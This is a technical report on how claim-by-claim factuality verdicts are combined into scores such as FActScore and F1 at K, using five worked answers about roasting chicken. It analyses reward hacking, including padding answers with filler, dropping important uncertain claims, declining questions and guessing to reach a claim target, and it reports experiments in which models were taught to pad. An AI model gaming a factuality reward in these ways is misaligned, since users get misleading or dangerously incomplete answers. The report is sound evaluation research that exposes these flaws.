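# Turning claim-by-claim verdicts into a score for long AI answers, and what each score rewards

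## Breaking a long answer into claims and judging each one

Claim-level scoring grades long answers from a language model. A checker splits the answer into short statements, judges each one against evidence, and combines the judgements into a single number. Researchers use that number to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its usual form by scoring biographies on the share of their facts that Wikipedia supports. The later checkers that *ElementCheck* (2026) compares still split, search and combine in much the same way, but they have room to differ in the formula they use to combine judgements. Depending on the formula, an answer with one dangerous error among nineteen true statements can score near the top of the scale or zero, and training on a formula pushes a model towards whatever that formula rewards.

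### Why single claims are easier to judge

Judging a long answer claim by claim is one approach to scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Someone with no medical training cannot grade two pages on drug interactions but can look up whether one named drug raises the blood level of another. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), most proposals for scalable oversight explicitly or implicitly divide a difficult task into smaller ones that are easier to evaluate.

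Even experts have trouble giving a long text a single verdict, because long texts are rarely all true or all false. Min and colleagues (2023) broke ChatGPT biographies into pieces of information and found an average of 4.4 pieces per sentence. 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported pieces. Under a strict true-or-false verdict, a biography with one error would fail just like one that was entirely made up.

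*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for human annotators to score how faithful a summary is to its source. Annotators either rated the summary as a whole or gave a yes or no to every clause, and the researchers averaged the clause answers. The study used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators for each. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 14.0 points with whole ratings and 7.8 with clause-by-clause ones. Some of that improvement is probably arithmetic, since errors partly cancel when many small judgements are averaged. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, which suggests that they measured much the same thing. When annotators judged only a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in nearly the same order as when they judged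 all of them (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical).

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because three annotators can share a mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a related problem for AI systems that do safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Splitting a task can improve supervision if the parts are easier to supervise than the whole, but someone must then put the parts together, and they argue that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. Claim checking has the same problem. If a verifier relies on one web page with a wrong figure, all the claims that depend on that figure pass or fail together, so twenty verdicts provide less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

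### Five answers about a chicken

Suppose that a user asks, "How do I roast a chicken so that it is safe to eat?", and gets one of five answers.

| Answer | Claims | True | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | A full recipe. The false claim gives 54 °C as the safe internal temperature; the right figure is 74 °C. |
| B | 20 | 19 | A full recipe with the right temperature. The false claim is a wrong year for the first pop-up poultry thermometer. |
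| C | 5 | 5 | Short: 74 °C inside, how to measure it, the risk of *Salmonella*, keeping raw meat apart, chilling leftovers. |
| D | 3 | 3 | Vague: undercooked chicken can make people ill, cooking times vary, hygiene matters. No temperature. |
| E | 40 | 39 | Answer A, wrong temperature included, plus 20 true facts about the history of chickens. |

The temperature matters more than anything else on the list. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the US agency that inspects meat, sets the minimum at 165 °F (74 °C). According to FSIS's *Information on Validation of Labeled Cooking Instructions*, that temperature gives at least a 7-log reduction of *Salmonella*, which means at most one bacterium in ten million survives. A cook who follows A or E and takes the bird out at 54 °C has no such assurance.

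Readers can judge the formulas that follow by first ranking the five answers from best to worst, as someone with a raw chicken on the counter would, and writing down the order. A formula that puts E above C would be very hard to justify.

### From answer to verdicts

The checker first extracts a list of claims from the answer. Each claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) say that the source text should entail every claim, the claims together should capture everything verifiable in the text, and each claim should keep its meaning when it stands alone. The last requirement can be hard to meet. In one of their examples, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government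 regulations", it may fail because a search turns up his opposition to regulation in health care. Likewise, the true claim that 63 °C is a safe temperature for a beef roast becomes false if the extractor drops the word "beef".

The claim extractor Claimify works through an answer sentence by sentence. It removes content that can't be verified, tries to resolve any ambiguity from context, and then splits the sentence into claims. If the sentence is still ambiguous, Claimify drops all of it, so nothing in it gets a verdict.

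Nobody has found a natural place to stop splitting an answer into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could keep splitting until reaching "California exists". Some checkers go nearly that far. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) show in *VERISCORE* that an earlier tool, SAFE, split one remark about a museum into four nested claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. The number of claims therefore depends on both the answer and the extractor. Even with one extractor, the claims can vary between runs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same answers twice and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

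The next step is to search for evidence. The VeriScore pipeline uses each claim as a Google query, and the verifier reads up to ten results. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles that a model writes from memory, searches only for the subject's name, so an article's wording cannot influence the evidence used to check it. *EAVer* (2026) uses one model for the whole job. The model groups the claims by subject and may skip the search for a group if it is highly confident in every claim in that group. This reduces the number of searches, but some verdicts then depend on the model's memory.

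The verifier is the person or model that gives the verdicts, together with the evidence it consults. The definition includes the evidence because "supported" means supported by a particular source. Min and colleagues deliberately chose that word over "true". Changing the source can change many verdicts. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, its passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

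A verdict is the judgement on one claim, and checkers differ in how many possible verdicts they use. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and was inconclusive for about 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the undecided claims into one "unsupported" class. *EAVer* uses the same two labels. *LLMpedia* keeps "refuted" and "insufficient" apart, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable, non-factual) and gives credit only for supported claims. Two labels are convenient, but they don't separate false claims from claims that merely lack evidence. The claim that chicken is safe at 54 °C, which any food-safety page contradicts, gets the same verdict as a true remark that nobody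 has written up online.

People can judge claims reasonably well. Song and colleagues' three annotators agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. Human and automated verifiers still make mistakes, but for the five chicken answers it is simplest to assume a perfect verifier, so that a claim is judged "supported" exactly when it is true.

### What aggregation has to decide

Aggregation combines the verdicts into a score. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and T the total number of claims. Answers A and B both have S = 19 and T = 20, so any formula that uses only S and T gives them the same score. To tell them apart, a score must also depend on which claim failed.

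Someone has to decide which claims count toward S and T before applying any formula, most obviously when an answer repeats itself. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and score perfectly on the share of supported claims. It reports that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily pass 80% on such metrics without conveying any substantial knowledge. After claims are extracted and before they are verified, *CORE* selects a set in which no claim follows from another, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who knew only the general topic. In A, five rewordings of "raw chicken can carry *Salmonella*" would then count once in both S and T.

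A score can treat irrelevant claims in three ways, and E shows how much the results differ. If the twenty facts about the history of chickens count like any others, E has S = 39 and T = 40, and it looks slightly better than A. VeriScore works this way, as Amatya and colleagues observe, because it credits a supported claim whether or not it bears on the question. If the checker removes those facts from both counts, as relevance filters such as SAFE's do, E goes back to 19 out of 20 and ties with A. If they stay in T but earn nothing in S, E has 19 out of 40 and looks far worse. Min and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant facts separately, and their published percentages add up only if those facts were counted in this third way. In this report, a filler claim is a true claim that does not help to answer the question.

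The methods also differ in how they treat text that nobody could verify. FActScore and SAFE extract everything, so an opinion or a figure of speech can enter T and fail. VeriScore skips opinion, fiction and advice, which is fairer to most writing but causes a problem for recipes, because they consist largely of advice. An extractor that ignores instructions would pick up the claim "The safe internal temperature of chicken is 54 °C" but may miss "Roast the chicken until it reaches 54 °C", even if that is the most dangerous sentence in the answer. In the five answers, every claim is written as a statement.

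Withheld claims are the hardest to count because they never appear in the answer. D never mentions a temperature, so no temperature claim counts toward S or T, and all three of its claims pass. In the extreme case, a model declines to answer, so T = 0 and there is no share to compute. Min and colleagues left refusals out of the average, while Amatya and colleagues gave zero to any response without claims. Amatya and colleagues show that this choice can greatly change a model's average. The same responses from one model, which had been trained into one-word replies, averaged 0.101 on general fact-seeking questions under their rule and 0.781 once they excluded the empty responses.

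### When the score becomes a reward

When a score is used only to measure, the model has written its answer without regard to the formula, so a loophole does damage only when an answer happens to fall into it. A training reward changes the answers themselves. If E outscores A, training pushes the model towards chicken history, and the next round of answers contains more of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that when developers optimise work to win human approval, the errors that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A formula can therefore work well for ranking finished models and still be a poor training reward.

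In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the scorer returns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Left to itself, this can carry a model a long way from ordinary prose. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises the average of

$$r(y) - \beta \log \rho(y), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

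where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* to a given question, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the frozen starting model give to that answer, ρ is the ratio between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence "KL penalty". A large β keeps the model close to its old habits and a small one gives it more freedom. The penalty limits how far the model moves, and it is blind to direction: a new habit of adding filler costs as much as an equally large shift towards getting temperatures right.

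Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward during training. It takes pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$

where ρ is the same ratio as in the KL penalty and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline for both. A claim-level score enters when someone builds the pairs. FLAME, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues re-ran, ranks a model's answers to factual questions by the share of their claims that the evidence supports. Such a ranking can pair C with A and prefer C. It cannot prefer B to A, because the two tie, and so no pair will ever teach the model that the temperature matters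 more than the date. The method also fixes its pairs before training starts, so they may come to resemble the model's current answers less and less. Reinforcement learning that scores fresh answers as it goes ("on-policy") avoids that particular problem.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not improve what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without intent when training exploits a gap in the reward formula. Amatya and colleagues describe such a gap in FactGRPO, a reward that credits supported claims and includes only a weak term for relevance. In their tests, the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained on it contained filler. The reward therefore encourages padding, but it is less clear whether the model learned to pad from it, since the untrained model padded its answers too.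 A relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model and 1.1 from the trained one. On general fact-seeking questions, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. Their reproduction of FactGRPO also ran for only a tenth of the published training, so the effect of a longer run is unknown.

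## Factual precision, the share of claims that are supported

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Factual precision (P) is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.95. P is also the probability that the evidence supports a claim picked at random from the answer. Jiang and colleagues call precision the most widely used indicator of how factual a model's text is. F1 at K, the subject of the next section, combines precision with one other measure.

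### What FActScore measures

Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task for FActScore because these consist mostly of specific facts that nobody would call a matter of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people well. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, S/T \;\middle|\; M \text{ responds} \,\right]$$

The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The second assumption is false for the chicken recipes.

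Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people and scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest, but they show the effect of the condition "M responds". InstructGPT almost never declined, while ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts. Counting each refusal as zero would lower InstructGPT's score to 42.3% and ChatGPT's to 50.0%, cutting ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to 8.

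The formula in the 2023 FActScore paper has no length penalty, although later papers, including one by Jiang and colleagues, say that FActScore has one. Under that formula, a perfect three-claim biography and a perfect sixty-claim biography get the same score. The penalty is in the software that the team released. According to a copy of the software's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the software lowers the score of any answer with fewer facts than a setting called gamma, which is 10 by default. Two groups that both report a "FActScore" may therefore have used different formulas, depending on whether they left the penalty on.

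Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could get a higher score by declining too often or by writing fewer facts, and they recommended publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score. In their comparison, two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had very similar precision at the same size, but at 13 billion parameters Vicuna wrote about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca about 17.

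### The case for precision

The best argument for precision is that it needs no list of what a complete answer contains, whereas any measure of completeness needs one in some form. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for example, each question has a rubric of required content, and a judge decides whether the answer meets, partially meets, omits or contradicts each item. A rubric for the chicken question would have to include the safe temperature, and someone would have to decide whether to include resting the meat or chilling the leftovers too. Cooks who disagree about that can still agree on which statements in a recipe are true.

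Measuring precision doesn't require a list of the facts an answer should contain, so a checker can score answers on any topic for which it has evidence. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one biography. They then built an automated checker, and its best variant for each model came within two percentage points of the human score. They used it to score 6,500 biographies of 500 people, written by twelve models and by humans. Having people check them all would have cost about $26,000, and measuring completeness would have required first preparing a separate list for each of the 500 people.

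Precision also suits some uses better than others, because it doesn't penalize omissions. An editor reviewing a draft encyclopedia article can see that a section on the subject's later life is missing but may not notice a wrong date, so precision measures most of what the editor needs to know. It is less useful to a cook, who usually can't tell what a recipe has left out.

Min and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to separate whether an answer is true from whether it is complete. A model's biography of Mary I of England says that she lost her place in the line of succession and became queen in 1553, but not how she regained her place. Its precision is high, but a reader who wanted to understand her life would consider the answer defective.

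### Scoring the five answers

With a perfect verifier, the five chicken answers score as follows.

| Answer | S / T | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| C: short, with the right temperature | 5 / 5 | 1.0 |
| D: vague, with no temperature | 3 / 3 | 1.0 |
| E: wrong temperature plus chicken history | 39 / 40 | 0.975 |
| A: full recipe, wrong temperature | 19 / 20 | 0.95 |
| B: full recipe, wrong thermometer date | 19 / 20 | 0.95 |

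Someone about to cook a chicken would probably rank B and C highest, D somewhere below them, and A and E last. Precision also puts C at the top, but it ties D with C and ranks B, a safe and complete recipe, below E, which could put the cook in hospital.

D scores well because vague claims are hard to get wrong. "Cooking times vary" is true of nearly any food in any oven, whereas "the safe temperature is 74 °C" would be false if the number were off by ten degrees. A more specific claim is more useful to the cook but can be wrong in more ways, and the formula penalizes errors but gives no credit for usefulness. B has 19 true claims and D has 3, yet D scores higher because B has one mistake about a thermometer.

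A and B get the same score, as they do under any formula that uses only S and T. Better evidence or a better verifier would not change this.

The length penalty in the released software would help a little. It would lower the scores of C and D, which have fewer than ten claims, and leave the other three unchanged. But it lowers the score of C, a good short answer, along with that of D, a vague one, and adding seven more platitudes to D would avoid the penalty.

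### When one more claim raises the score

Suppose that an answer has S supported claims out of T, and that a model could add one more, which has probability p of being true. On average the new precision will be (S + p)/(T + 1). This is higher than the old precision when

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T} \;\iff\; T(S+p) > S(T+1) \;\iff\; p > \frac{S}{T}$$

Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision, S/T. This is the inclusion threshold for precision. The verdicts aren't available while the model is writing, but the same rule holds if S/T is replaced by the average probability that the claims already in the answer are true. The claims need not be independent, because correlated errors make a single answer's score more erratic without changing its average.

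Take five candidate claims with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and delete the least certain one each time.

| Probabilities of the claims kept | Expected precision | Expected number of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.808 | 4.04 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.885 | 3.54 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.947 | 2.84 |
| 0.99, 0.95 | 0.970 | 1.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

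Expected precision is 0.81 with all five claims and rises with every deletion, to 0.99 with one. The first deletion is easy to defend, since a claim that is as likely to be false as true may do more harm than good. The last two are harder to defend, because going from three claims to one gains about four points of precision but loses almost two true claims. Unless all the claims are equally certain, deleting the least certain one always raises expected precision, because it is below the average of the others, so the answer with the highest expected precision is the single claim that the model is surest of.

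The threshold also rises with the quality of the rest of the answer. If the other claims average a 0.4 probability of being true, adding a claim at 0.5 raises the expected score, but if they average 0.97, adding a claim at 0.9 lowers it. Suppose the 0.9 claim in the table is the safe temperature for chicken, and the two claims above it are that raw chicken can carry bacteria and that ovens differ. Including the temperature then lowers the expected score, and leaving it out produces an answer much like D.

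Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by three systems, and in all three, precision was markedly lower later in a biography than at the start. They suggest this is because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and because early errors lead to later ones. A model could therefore raise its precision just by stopping sooner. The section on training discusses whether training on precision actually leads models to do this.

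### Raising the score with filler

Besides leaving out doubtful claims, a model can raise its precision by adding claims that are sure to be true. Adding k such claims changes precision to (S + k)/(T + k), which approaches 1 as k grows. The one error in A lowers the score by a twentieth. In E, which adds twenty facts about chicken history, the same error lowers it by a fortieth. With eighty such facts it would lower it by a hundredth, though the danger to the cook is the same in every case.

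Jiang and colleagues tested how far this can go. They wrote two bad biographies by hand for each of five people from the FActScore data. One was uninformative, made of claims that would be true of almost anybody. The other repeated easy facts and, where a fact was uncertain, listed the alternatives. Using these as examples, they had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write many more texts in each style. They then fine-tuned Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on the results, so that an ordinary request for a biography would produce one of the two styles. The following scores are for a test set of 112 people, with FActScore alone and with Core's filter added.

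| Biographies from | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

The paper's summary that such models easily pass 80% holds here for the uninformative style but slightly overstates the scores of the repetitive one. With SAFE, which checks claims against web search, the repetitive Mistral reached 80.6%. GPT-2 can produce few correct facts about most of the people in the test, yet its uninformative biographies scored 28 points higher than a far better model's ordinary ones. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model must be able to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat one.

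In a second experiment, the team tested whether padding could hide false claims. They extracted the supported claims from Mistral's ordinary biographies, made some of them false, merged the claims back into a text, and appended sentences from the uninformative model. The false claims lowered precision from 54.0% to 47.7%. Appending six sentences raised it to 54.2%, just above the original, and appending ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the altered text scored 41.0% before padding and 42.2% after ten sentences, well below the 49.6% for the unaltered text.

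In both experiments, researchers taught the models the trick. The results show that very poor text can get a high precision score, but not that a model rewarded for precision would learn to write such text without being taught.

In mathematical form, Core picks the claims with the largest total weight that do not follow from one another:

$$\max_{x} \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i$$

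Here x is 1 for a selected claim and 0 for a rejected one. Because extractors sometimes invent claims, a set share of the selected claims must also follow from the answer's own text. The weight w measures how informative a claim is. The user or a language model first writes some "bleached" claims that are true of practically any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A second model estimates the claim's probability given each bleached claim, and the weight is the smallest value of −log(probability). If "she played professional football" has a 5% probability given "she is a person", its weight is about 3 using natural logarithms, while "she is alive or has died" has a weight of roughly zero. Core drops any claim that a bleached claim entails, and precision is then the plain share of the remaining claims that are supported.

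The weights also penalize hedging by listing several possible answers. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could claim both heads and tails and be right about one of them, for a precision of 50%. If the extractor also lists the combined claim, "heads and tails", that claim is so improbable that its weight exceeds that of the two separate claims combined. Core then keeps only the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores 0.

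Core would probably remove much of chicken answer D, since "hygiene matters" is true of any cooking question. It might not remove the padding in E, because facts about the domestication of chickens are distinct and quite surprising, so they get high weights. To handle this, Jiang and colleagues include an optional relevance judgement, which sets a claim's weight to zero if the sentence it came from isn't relevant to the question. With that judgement, E's score would fall back to 0.95. A and B would remain tied if both false claims survived the filter, because each surviving claim still counts once.

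The filler in ordinary answers raises their precision too. Amatya and colleagues recalculated precision, giving credit only to claims that were both supported and relevant. Among models that answered at length, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general fact-seeking questions. These drops are upper limits, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of the relevance filter's decisions to reject a claim.

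### How finely the text is split

The same answer can get a different precision score depending on how the extractor splits it into claims. Min and colleagues' instructions to their extractor include an example stating that the astronaut Michael Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA in 1963. The example splits this into five claims, starting with "Collins became an astronaut" and adding a detail each time until the last one includes the year. If the year were wrong, four of the five claims would still pass, but the statement would fail if checked as a single claim.

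How the extractor splits claims can affect A's score as much as padding does. If it splits each of A's 19 true claims in two and leaves the false one whole, A scores 38/39, or 0.974, almost the same as E with its twenty historical facts. If it instead splits only the false claim, into two claims that both fail, A scores 19/21, or 0.905. People also disagree with the extractor about where to split. Annotators who reviewed its output for Min and colleagues split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

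In the cleanest test of splitting, the Core experiments, Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's splitting instructions with a more fine-grained set and left the rest of the checker unchanged. Average precision barely changed for ordinary biographies, from 54.0% to 53.9%, but it fell from 83.0% to 75.9% for the uninformative Mistral biographies and rose from 35.4% to 40.5% for GPT-2's repetitive ones. Finer splitting can therefore raise or lower precision. Its effect on average scores seems small until the text becomes odd, which is still a concern for training because training can make text odd.

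Changing more of the checker moves scores much further. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) re-scored published biographies from ten models, using open models as extractor and verifier. GPT-4 had scored 73.1% and 59.9% in the two original set-ups, which used the same extractor with different verifiers. In the new set-up it scored 50.1%. The verifier alone accounts for the first 13 points of the drop, but the last 10 could come from either component, because both changed. The ten models ranked in the same order as in the first set-up. The ranking in the second differed only in that ChatGPT was half a point ahead of GPT-4. This suggests that rankings can survive a change of checker, although these models were easy to tell apart, with scores from 17% to 73% in the first set-up. The scores themselves changed so much that a precision of 60% from one checker can't be compared with 60%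 from another.

### Answers with no claims

An evaluator can leave out answers with no claims or score them as zero. The choice barely matters for a model that always writes several paragraphs, but for the model with one-word replies, leaving those answers out raises factual precision from 0.101 to 0.781. That model came from FAITH, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced. They trained it on the short reference answers in question-answering datasets.

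On the 248 general fact-seeking questions, the FAITH model averaged 0.1 claims per answer. Its average precision was 0.101 under the zero rule and 0.781 when answers without claims were excluded. The untrained model's precision under the zero rule was 0.618, which falls between the two. Dividing 0.101 by 0.781 gives 0.13, so only about 32 of the 248 answers contained any claims, and the 0.781 average is based on those.

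Even when empty answers score zero, nearly empty ones can score high. A biography whose only claim is the person's correct profession gets a perfect score. On biographies, the same FAITH model averaged 0.6 claims per answer and still had the highest precision of the six models compared, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model, though this difference was not statistically significant.

The two conventions also create opposite incentives for declining questions. In Min and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's precision ranged from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. On a test split evenly between these two groups, ChatGPT would average 48% if it answered everything. If it declined all the questions about obscure people, it would average 80% with refusals excluded and 40% with refusals counted as zero. When refusals are excluded, a model raises its average by declining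 any question on which it would score below that average. When they count as zero, declining never helps, and even a biography that is 84% unsupported scores higher than a refusal.

A third option is to add 1 to the denominator, so that an empty answer scores 0/1. FactGRPO, another of the five methods, uses S/(1 + T) as the main term of its reward. Amatya and colleagues point out that, besides avoiding division by zero, this gives the higher score to whichever of two equally precise answers has more claims. For the five candidate claims, the expected score is 0.495 with one claim, 0.647 with two, 0.710 with three, 0.708 with four and 0.673 with all five, so a model would now do best to keep three claims instead of one. The ranking of the chicken answers also changes. E comes first with 0.95, A and B score 0.90, C falls to 0.83 and D falls to 0.75.

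## Recall for open-ended answers and the F1 at K score

Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so the vague answer D can tie with C. Recall accounts for omissions by measuring the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. A recipe with 15 of the 20 facts a cook needs has a recall of 0.75. The verdicts provide the count of 15, but someone has to come up with the total of 20.

### Why nobody can count the relevant facts

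In ordinary classification, the number of relevant items is known. If experts have marked 40 out of 1,000 medical articles as being about diabetes, a program that finds 30 of those 40 has a recall of 0.75. For an open-ended question such as how to roast a chicken, nobody has marked the relevant facts, and cooks would disagree about which ones to mark. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which introduced FactGRPO, explains that most automatic scores concentrate on precision because it is difficult to find all the relevant facts.

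For some questions, no such count exists even in principle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, began building a recall benchmark by removing questions with many legitimate answers, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo. Two good answers to that question might have no restaurants in common.

### Recall at K

VeriScore replaces the unknown count with a target number, K. Song and colleagues took the idea from SAFE. Recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K:

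$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. A model's VeriScore is its average F1 at K over the prompts in one domain, such as biographies. (The formula for S printed in the VeriScore paper also divides by the number of claims. This looks like a slip, since the text calls S the number of supported claims and the formula for precision then divides by the number of claims again.)

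A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. With K = 20, answer D has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.15. Their harmonic mean is 0.26, while their ordinary average would be 0.575, which is high for an answer that gives the cook almost no information.

Song and colleagues set K separately for each domain, as the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested. With sixteen models and 50 prompts per domain, K was 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations, 26 for biographies, and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers.

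The formula becomes much simpler when S is at most K, because the cap then has no effect:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\cdot\frac{S}{T}\cdot\frac{S}{K}}{\frac{S}{T}+\frac{S}{K}} = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Once S exceeds K, recall stays at 1, so the score depends only on precision and equals 2P/(1 + P). The short form also implies that an answer with exactly K claims has an F1 equal to its precision. An answer with fewer claims scores below its precision, and an answer with more than K claims scores above it if any of them are false.

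### K decides the ranking

The five chicken answers score as follows for three values of K. FactAlign, another of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, uses the largest value, 100.

| Answer | S / T | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: wrong temperature plus chicken history | 39 / 40 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.557 |
| A: full recipe, wrong temperature | 19 / 20 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.317 |
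| B: full recipe, wrong thermometer date | 19 / 20 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.317 |
| C: short, with the right temperature | 5 / 5 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.095 |
| D: vague, with no temperature | 3 / 3 | 0.750 | 0.261 | 0.058 |

D now ranks last for every K in the table, which is an improvement over precision scores. C ranks first at K = 5, but it drops to fourth at K = 6, with a score of 0.909, and at K = 20 it scores far below the dangerous answers A and E.

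If these five answers were the whole pool, the median rule would give K = 20, because their claim counts are 3, 5, 20, 20 and 40. If two more models each added an answer with five claims, the median would fall to 5, and C's score would rise from 0.40 to 1.0 even though C had not changed.

No choice of K puts B above E, because E has higher precision and more supported claims. A and B still tie for every K. Adding recall deals with the problem of answers that say too little, but it gives E a second benefit from padding. The padding still makes the error a smaller share of E's claims, and now it also counts towards the target of K supported claims. With K = 100, the twenty facts about the history of chickens raise the score from 0.317 to 0.557.

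### When a guess raises the score

Suppose again that an answer has S supported claims out of T and that a model could add one more, which has probability p of being true. As long as the number of supported claims cannot pass K, the expected score rises when

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{T+1+K} > \frac{2S}{T+K} \;\iff\; p > \frac{S}{T+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

The inclusion threshold is half the answer's current score. The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.5, and for most answers it is well below that. F1 at K can therefore reward a model for adding a claim that is more likely false than true.

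For example, suppose K is 10 and the model has the five candidate claims from the discussion of precision, whose probabilities of being true are 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. After those five, it has only guesses left, each with a 30% chance of being true.

| Claims included | Expected precision | Expected F1 at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The surest one | 0.990 | 0.180 |
| The surest three | 0.947 | 0.437 |
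| All five | 0.808 | 0.539 |
| All five and one guess | 0.723 | 0.543 |
| All five and five guesses | 0.554 | 0.554 |

The model would do best to stop after one claim if the score were precision, but F1 at 10 rewards it for continuing until it has at least ten claims, of which only about five and a half are likely to be true. The first guess raises the score from 0.539 to 0.543 because its 0.3 chance of being true is above the threshold of 0.27. Each later guess raises the score slightly further, because the threshold moves toward 0.3 as guesses are added but never reaches it.

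The reason for such a low threshold is easier to see if the denominator is split up:

$$T + K = 2S + (T - S) + (K - S)$$

The second term is the number of unsupported claims, and the third is the number of claims by which the answer falls short of the target. Each such claim adds 1 to the denominator, so an unsupported claim lowers the score as much as a missing one. This equal weighting may be reasonable for a list of leads that a researcher will check anyway, but it is hard to defend for a recipe, where a guessed temperature can do more harm than a missing one.

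The threshold is also lowest for the models with the lowest scores. In Song and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, GPT-4o averaged 56.7% on biographies and Gemma 2B, a very small model, averaged 4.6%. If an answer scores GPT-4o's average and has fewer than K supported claims, adding another claim raises its expected score when that claim has more than about a 28% chance of being true. At Gemma's average, the threshold is 2.3%.

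Once an answer has K supported claims, the score depends on precision alone, and the threshold for adding another claim is again very close to S/T. With K = 20, answer A has a threshold of 19/40, or 0.475. One more true claim would bring it to 20 out of 21 and raise the threshold to about 0.95. A claim with a 60% chance of being true is therefore worth adding just before the target but not just after it. A model can't determine exactly when it has reached K supported claims, so in practice the change would be more gradual, but the best strategy is still to add claims freely up to the target and then be very cautious.

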